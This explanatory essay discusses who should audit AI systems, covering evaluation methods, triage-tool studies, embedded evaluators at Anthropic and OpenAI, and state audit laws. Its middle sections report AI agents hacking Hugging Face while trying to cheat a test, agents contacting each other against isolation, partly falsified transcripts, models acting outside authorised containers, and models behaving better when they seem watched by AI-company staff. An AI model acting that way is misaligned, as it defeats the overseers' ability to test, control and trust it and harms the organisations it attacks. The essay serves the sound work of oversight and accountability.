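# Who should audit AI systems, and what people who are not engineers need in order to do it

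## What an AI audit is and which parts can be taken from the developer

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer (the company that builds it), against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Accountants audit company books in this sense, and inspectors audit aircraft makers. In AI, the developer usually tests the system itself or sets the terms on which others may test it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the makers of the most capable models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Many researchers, and lately some legislators, want other people to do part of this work, but they disagree about which part and which people.

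Suppose a hospital buys an AI triage assistant. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant recommends how soon they should see a doctor, if at all. The vendor built the product on a general language model that it rents from a larger AI company. The vendor is a developer, and the hospital is a deployer because it uses the system in its own work. Before patients depend on the assistant, someone should check whether it tells people who are having heart attacks that they don't need a doctor.

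The vendor's engineers could test the system, and presumably have. The hospital could hire an audit firm. It could also give the job to its compliance officer, who checks that the hospital obeys the law and its own rules, or to its emergency doctors, who know which cases fool junior colleagues. Patients could test the system too, because they know how frightened people describe chest pain, which rarely matches the textbook description.

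Doctors have already run tests of this kind. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, all from the emergency department of a university hospital in Thessaloniki, tried several language models on 39,375 past patients (*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, 2026). In New York, doctors at the Icahn School of Medicine tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers, within weeks of its launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using the guidelines of 56 medical societies. The team ran every scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance, for 960 interactions in all. In more than half of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary.

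### Evaluation, verification and audit

The New York study was an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system does, scored against stated criteria. Verification is narrower, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming whether a specific claim is true. If the vendor's brochure promises that the assistant catches 95% of strokes, verification means checking that figure. One external check of this kind tested a model that Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63, far below the advertised performance, on a scale where 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

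An audit can include any number of evaluations and verifications, but it also examines the organisation around the system. An auditor at the hospital would ask whether the vendor retests after each update, who reads the assistant's warnings and what happens to complaints, and would then sign a conclusion. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions for an audit from aerospace. The auditors must be independent and external. Their process must be systematic and traceable, and follow a standard or certification scheme. They must also test at the level where the fault would arise, so finding a fault of the whole system requires testing the whole system. For example, a language model may give excellent advice on its own, but patients may still be harmed because the warning appears on a screen that nobody watches.

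The conclusion also has limits, which tend to get lost when only a test score is reported. Kalkar and colleagues would restrict every finding to a stated version of the system and to stated uses, users and setting. An audit of the assistant in an adult emergency department would then not cover next year's version or the children's ward.

Some writers use these words differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining the technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues keep the word "audit" and grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

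A tester with black-box access sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. The hospital's doctors would have this once they had a login. A tester with white-box access also sees the numerical weights that training produced and the calculations behind each answer. The vendor may well lack white-box access itself, since it rents the underlying model.

Someone then has to score the answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For a patient with crushing chest pain, the rubric might add points for advice to call an ambulance and subtract points for advice to try an antacid first. Doctors can apply a rubric by hand, but this is slow and expensive for thousands of answers, so many testers use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs.

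### The jobs within an audit

An audit consists of six jobs: choosing the criteria, supplying access and computing power, running the tests, judging the results, publishing them and fixing the faults. Different people can do each job. An outsider may run tests that the developer chose, using computing time that the developer paid for, so it is worth asking which jobs in an "independent" audit were independent of the developer.

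For the triage assistant, choosing the criteria means deciding what counts as a mistake. Sending home a patient who is having a stroke is one. Someone must also decide whether sending a patient with a sprained ankle to the emergency department is a mistake, and how many such referrals the hospital would accept to catch one more stroke. The vendor could decide, or the doctors, or a body outside both. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, safety monitoring, transparency and training. A Connecticut law of May 2026 more sharply separates setting the criteria from assessing systems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state sets the risk standards, and up to five outside organisations assess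 AI systems against them in a pilot programme.

An audit's result can depend heavily on its criteria. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data from the ChatGPT Health study. The study's finding about emergencies comes from four of its 60 scenarios, the only ones for which "emergency department now" was the single right answer. Each ran in 16 versions, and the tool understated the urgency in 33 of the 64 replies, or 51.6%. For 24 of the 60 scenarios, the physicians had accepted either of two levels of urgency. If they had been stricter about some of those, the 51.6% figure would have covered more cases and might have been quite different.

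Access is harder to take from the developer, because the developer holds the system. A contract or a law can oblige the developer to open it, but someone at the company still has to do so. Anyone with money can buy computing power, but the developer sometimes pays for it. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, investigated the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it ran on credits OpenAI had paid for. This need not have biased the findings, but METR would have had to look for other money if OpenAI had withdrawn the credits.

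The people who run a test need not be the people who score it. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes two ways hospitals can test software that outlines organs on radiotherapy scans when buying it. Some hospitals get trial access and run the software themselves. Others send their scans to the vendor, which runs the software and returns the outlines. These hospitals still judge the results, but they have to trust that the vendor ran the same version it sells.

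Judging is not mechanical, though it looks like the most mechanical of the jobs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one asthma emergency to five language models, 25 times in each of two formats. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the right level of urgency 4 times when it had to answer with a letter from A to D, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in free text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 0 times with letters and 25 times in free text, while two of Anthropic's Claude models were right all 25 times in both formats.

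Free text is not necessarily the fairer test. When the same researchers ran six models on the four emergency scenarios from the ChatGPT Health study, the effect reversed, with the models under-triaging 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free text. Every free-text failure was advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so two AI judges had to put same-day advice in one or the other, and the answers they put in the lower category counted as failures.

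A physician on the team then reviewed 15 disputed answers. The physician agreed with at least one AI judge about what the model had recommended in all 15, but the physician's own view of what would have been appropriate fell within the official range in only 6. The team had picked these cases because of disagreement, so this result is weak evidence about the official answers in general, and another doctor might have judged differently. Still, most of the disagreement in these cases was with the criteria, not with how the judges read the answers, so a hospital that replaced its AI judge would not have fixed the main problem.

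Developers typically show outsiders non-public information under individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The hospital's audit firm would also have to decide, on a smaller scale, who may read its report. If only the vendor may read it, it won't help the next hospital that is considering buying the system.

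The developer still has to fix the faults an audit finds. The hospital can switch the assistant off, keep it away from children or have a nurse confirm every "stay at home", but neither the hospital nor an audit firm can retrain the model. Even the vendor may be unable to fix the fault if it is in the model that the vendor rents. Brundage and colleagues point to tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. Auditors also should not repair the systems they audit, because they would be checking their own work at the next audit.

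### What "decoupling accountability" moves

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation tool for people who do not program, and describes it as "decoupling AI accountability from the teams that built the systems being assessed". The tool would let a compliance officer or a doctor assess a model without relying on the engineers who made it. "Accountability" here means having to submit to examination. The word can also mean liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, which the proposal does not move.

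If the triage assistant tells a man having a heart attack to lie down and rest, the law and the contract between the hospital and the vendor determine who owes compensation. Having an outsider run the tests does not by itself change who owes it, although an audit report might serve as evidence of how careful each side had been.

In medicine, liability for AI tools in use often lies with clinicians and local health facilities rather than the developer, according to *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, and both are often poorly equipped to prevent inappropriate use. Davis and colleagues similarly say that companies that build on someone else's model may have to answer for failures in technology they hardly control. Having the hospital run the tests therefore carries some risk, because the vendor may later argue that the hospital checked and accepted the product. Legislators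 can address liability separately from any rule about who tests. In October 2026, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Who does the auditing now

Davis and colleagues partly answer how often outsiders do this work. They carried out a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic, of what they call system integration audits. These audits look beyond the model to how an AI system works with its data, its users and the software around it. Their examples would suit the hospital well. One audit checks whether transferring patients' records into a diagnostic model introduces errors, and another looks at how physicians use an AI system's recommendations in triage.

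The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Healthcare was the most common field, with 20 documents. Thirty-eight of the documents (65.5%) only propose or sketch an approach to auditing and do not apply an existing one. Only 26 (44.8%) use the word "auditor", usually without indicating the auditor's position or qualifications.

The other 32 documents name no auditor, though people still do the work. Developers take part in 27 of the 58 audits and domain experts (specialists in the field of use, such as radiologists) in 26. Ordinary users take a leading role in 23. Most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor. Davis and colleagues give no exact count of the exceptions, but they report that nearly three quarters of the audits take an internal approach. They suspect that access explains much of this, since insiders are the ones who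 can reach the datasets and the model's parameters. Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits look more like evaluations when measured against the conditions from aerospace.

The figures describe research papers better than commercial practice, because the search ran mainly through academic databases, and the reviewers warn that it may under-represent work by industry and community groups. The search is also two years old, and several US states have passed laws since. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most capable models to undergo yearly independent audits for catastrophic risks. California has created an official status for independent verifiers, which organisations can earn by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law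 does not require developers or deployers to hire one. Neither law would require anyone to audit the hospital's triage assistant.

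## The case for testing inside the company

Since no law obliges anyone else to test the hospital's triage assistant, most of the testing will fall to the vendor's own engineers. They are also well placed to do it, because they know how the product has changed between versions and which shortcuts they took in building it. They can test a version before release and, if it sends stroke patients home, hold it back and change it. The hospital's doctors might discover the same fault only after the hospital had bought the product.

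*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out a procedure for internal audits. Raji and colleagues argued that outside auditors usually arrive after launch and cannot see training data or unfinished versions of a model, which companies guard as trade secrets, while an internal team can see both. The team first establishes what the system is for and which of the company's principles apply, identifies the people who build it and the people it could affect, and collects the documentation. Before launch, it tests the system and judges the results against those principles. Raji and colleagues borrowed much of this from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and they regarded internal audit as one check among several.

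The companies that make the most capable models now do a lot of this work. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models and keeps fuller private versions. One section of its February 2026 report covered the risk that AI will speed up its own development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's staff relied on internal suites of AI research tasks, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how employees use the models. OpenAI's staff test trained models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure a model is trained or scored on.

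The argument for inside testing has become stronger since 2020, because some serious failures now happen before there is a product for an outsider to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so an outside audit before launch would have missed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

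OpenAI's staff also had the power to change those procedures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now pays closer attention to its agents' written reasoning and to the tools they use. But the safeguards failed even though the staff were inside the company the whole time. The activity that led up to the breach began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

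A second weakness of internal testing is that the company decides what to disclose about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that in his own company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In August, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He requested the logs and asked how often a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment the company had set for it. Anthropic replied, but Casar (2026) wrote back that it had released no logs and had not addressed how often this had happened.

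Even a long and careful internal report can contain weak arguments that its writers don't notice. METR (2026) reviewed the February section on AI research and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey, for instance, gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Models may also behave differently for the people who build them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. If they hold more widely, a company's own testers will see slightly better behaviour than its customers do,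 and so will any outsider whom the model takes for an employee.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work in the developer's offices with nearly the same access as its staff but don't report to the same managers. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The later inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was a short, early example of on-site work, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents the investigators' terms unusually well.

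The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI, though the original plan was for two at the end of July. After reading their first report, OpenAI invited them back for two days to clear up how it had put the data together. When they pointed out in their second report that the data were still incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set and invited them back again. METR took no fee, though it accepted the computing credits already mentioned.

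OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and an archive of the messages the agents had sent one another. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had made contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored their test so that they could cheat on it.

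The two sides had agreed on seven questions. The investigators were to establish which models took part and whether OpenAI also used them internally; what instructions the agents had; what they did, and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they actively concealed their actions; whether they worked together; and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for any inquiry of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

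The agreement excluded every other question, so the investigators could say very little about the company, though they could say a great deal about the agents. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' unsanctioned communication during training since May and the continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. METR had earlier proposed also examining how such behaviour arises in training and whether it is part of a wider pattern, but the agreement dropped both questions.

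The investigators also could not query the main model, so they could not put it back in the same situation and see what it did. This may not have been a restriction aimed at outsiders, since OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either. The three investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. One automated search for transcripts that the agents had partly falsified found 96, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases that the investigators knew of.

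OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

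The investigators disclose in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that the worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been sharper.

OpenAI wrote its own account, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check. It covers some of what they had to leave out, including why the safeguards failed. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of its own conduct and the word of advisers it chose. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call the six-day inquiry the sole external investigation and note that the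 breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

The inquiry was still useful. Nobody with an ordinary login could have read those transcripts, and the return visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, when it was the name of an agent. But the case doesn't show whether embedded evaluators will criticise their hosts, because the agreed questions did not cover the host's conduct. Six days is also too short for evaluators to form friendships with staff that might influence them, and no second team investigated the same breach on different terms.

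### Amodei's proposal and what has come of it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the development of AI because of the Hugging Face breach and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. As a first step, he proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

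The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started this kind of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

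On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment under this access, which examined how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, starting in August, and included about fifteen staff interviews, and Anthropic did not pay for it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

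### Capture and redaction

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He expects embedded auditors to settle in, with a badge, a desk and Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

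Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. This conflicts somewhat with his first objection, because an auditor who spends months talking to the staff will get to know them. Amodei could reply that evaluators need some familiarity with the staff to understand the company, and that it can be limited, for example by rotating the evaluators or having colleagues who never visit the company review their drafts. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make any one team's friendships with staff matter less.

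Amodei can also cite METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same eleven weeks. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and a thoroughly captured evaluator would probably not have published that. METR had been blunter in May about the February report, though that may be because the August report was better.

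Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. The bar on redacting unfavourable findings only partly addresses their concerns, because it depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. An unfavourable finding may also well rest on proprietary evidence that Anthropic is entitled to remove.

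METR's right to disclose redactions is probably the better safeguard. METR is allowed to tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster.

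That reason partly supports Edwards. Keeping research secrets from competitors clearly serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but a company that sincerely believed AI was advancing too fast would probably keep them too. Readers cannot tell the two motives apart, and they have to take much of the evidence for METR's estimate on trust.

However, the amount of redaction is a poor measure of interference. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far less confidential information to reveal than the team with employee-like access.

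OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access on 12 September. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company published principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems they find before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well the alignment tests that OpenAI's own staff run capture behaviour such as deception.

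Many safety researchers think this falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it is not employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

These arrangements are voluntary, which also weakens the precedent Amodei cites from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors answer to a regulator and the bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five elements of a law on the most capable models.

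## The case for outside auditors

Supporters of outside auditing usually want auditors to have a firmer guarantee of access than an invitation from the company, because they think even well-meaning developers have a conflict of interest.

The vendor of the triage assistant gains from a good test result, since hospitals are unlikely to buy an assistant that misses heart attacks. The vendor also chooses the tests, including the cases, the answer format and the passing score. These choices can decide the result, as the answer format did in the asthma example. The vendor also writes the report and can leave out tests that went badly. A hospital that reads of a 95% success rate therefore cannot tell whether the assistant is safe or the test was lenient.

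Suppose that 50 of the 100 triage assistants on the market are safe. The safe ones pass any reasonable test, while the unsafe ones pass easy tests and mostly fail hard ones. If every vendor picks its own test, all 100 can pass, and a hospital that buys a product that passed has only a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Now suppose that an outside auditor sets a test that catches 40 of the 50 unsafe products. Sixty products pass, 50 of them are safe, and the hospital's chance rises to 83%.

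Nobody in this example has to lie, because engineers may sincerely prefer the tests they know, which are often the ones they had in mind when they built the product. The vendors of the safe assistants lose too, because hospitals cannot distinguish their products from the others. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to want outside auditors.

The argument for outside auditors is weaker where buyers have other ways to learn how well a system works. A vendor whose assistant often fails will lose customers and may lose lawsuits, and a hospital can run its own tests. But these checks work best on frequent, visible failures. If the assistant wrongly sends home one stroke patient in a thousand, a single hospital may take years to notice.

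The argument shows only that readers should discount the developer's report. They have no reason to believe an outsider's report unless the outsider is competent and has different incentives. A developer that can choose its auditor may pick a lenient one instead of picking a lenient test.

### Lessons from other kinds of audit

Raji, who was lead author of the 2020 procedure for internal audits, also sees a need for outside auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that employees and hired consultants cannot properly scrutinise a company when honest findings would go against its interests. They say Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models that later became important to its products. (Google disputes that it dismissed one of them, Timnit Gebru.) They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers'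 warnings about bias and misinformation. These are well-known anecdotes, and companies may act on many other warnings that the public never hears about.

Even an audit by a hired consultant can go wrong if the audited company controls publication. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants and paid the consultancy ORCAA for an audit. They therefore define external oversight as work by people who have no employment or contract with the company. By that definition, an audit firm that the vendor hires is doing internal oversight, even if people call it a third party. METR's work at Anthropic would probably count as internal too, because the two agreed on its terms. The New York doctors who tested ChatGPT Health would count as external, although people don't usually call such academic work an audit.

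Auditors who are independent of the company can also miss problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. It began to do so only after academics and activists had published an audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST had no product to sell, so a conflict of interest does not explain why the criteria it chose left out a problem that other outsiders noticed.

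Raji and colleagues then compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, telecommunications, transport and healthcare. They looked at how each system picks its targets and keeps auditors independent, what access and legal protection auditors get, what qualifications they need, and what happens after the audit. Nearly all the systems have specific standards, such as the federal standard that inspectors use to check whether a farm's produce is organic. The systems differ more on who does the work and who pays. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private firms test children's toys. Private auditors are more likely to take their fee from the company they audit.

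They use this comparison to propose measures for AI, including a national system for reporting incidents, an audit oversight board, and better access for auditors. Incident reports would help decide what to audit. A vendor is unlikely to disclose its assistant's worst mistakes, but nurses could report that the assistant had sent a stroke patient home, and several such reports could trigger an audit. An oversight board could vet the auditors, so that the vendor would not be the only judge of their competence. Access rules would matter most for outsiders whom the vendor would never invite.

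The comparison does not prove that the same institutions would work for AI, because a farm changes slowly and an inspector can see most of it. Raji and colleagues themselves conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable, and that much depends on how legislators design the system around them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues think public information and public products are not enough to establish whether the most capable models are safe, because many of the relevant details are confidential and often should stay so. Their auditors would need to see training processes, records of safety decisions and, where the audit requires it, the inside of the model. But the contracts that usually govern such access would make the auditors internal under the stricter definition in *Outsider Oversight*. Unless a law requires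 companies to give access, outsiders often have to choose between having no ties to the company and seeing what they need.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, as the peak of current practice. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. AAL-3 goes further, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

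For the triage assistant, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the version the vendor provided and read the vendor's account of how it handles complaints. At AAL-2, the auditor would also interview the staff and read the complaints. At AAL-4, the auditor would have established that the vendor had not prepared a better-behaved version for the audit or deleted the worst complaints. The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how far off AAL-4 is, because the investigators had to notice the gaps in OpenAI's data themselves.

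Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and call for research and pilots. So nobody can yet buy an audit that would fully answer the conflict-of-interest argument. A lower-level audit can still be useful, as long as readers know which level it is.

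The proposal also includes safeguards for the auditors' independence:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for the auditor who would accept the narrowest scope.
- People moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait through a cooling-off period, in both directions, so that an auditor could not examine last year's employer or angle for a job with this year's client.
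- Auditors would depend less on the companies they audit for their income. Brundage and colleagues do not settle on a method and say only that people should urgently explore other ways of paying.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution between AI companies and auditors to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that AI safety claims now rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That is true of most work that requires confidential access, but the New York doctors and the government institutes that test models are exceptions. If companies paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the auditors, an auditor would have much less to gain from pleasing a particular company. The companies might still press the clearinghouse to be lenient.

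Brundage and colleagues would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress set up after Enron's collapse to oversee accounting firms. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or might, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, and these organisations would gain work if governments adopted the proposal. But the safeguards would bind these organisations too, and not every contributor endorses every claim.

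### Who counts as qualified and independent

No US federal law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

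*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the White House published on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the hiring deadline comes first, the auditor may start before there are standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards. This could work well if the auditor helps to find gaps in the drafts, but an auditor that shapes the standards will later be judging partly its own work.

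The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if customers came to expect accreditation. She is still right about the gap, because a company could hire the firm that had helped design its controls and truthfully say it had hired an external auditor.

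Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York had already passed laws on the most capable models, but these only require large developers to describe how they use third parties. As of December 2026, no developer has to comply with the Illinois audit requirement. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

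According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An ordinary audit firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the results. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the results don't affect this year's fee.

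The auditor will also check compliance with the Illinois law, under which each developer writes and publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer therefore chooses much of what it is audited against. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework, which would be worth knowing, but the framework might still be weak.

California has started by regulating auditors, through two laws enacted this year and described in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. The other creates a registry and bars unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits. The governor signed both in September, so most of the work of defining a good auditor is still to be done. Virginia has asked a legislative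 commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators may consider a bill early in 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped to shape the measures it describes, advising on the Illinois wording and testifying on the California bills.

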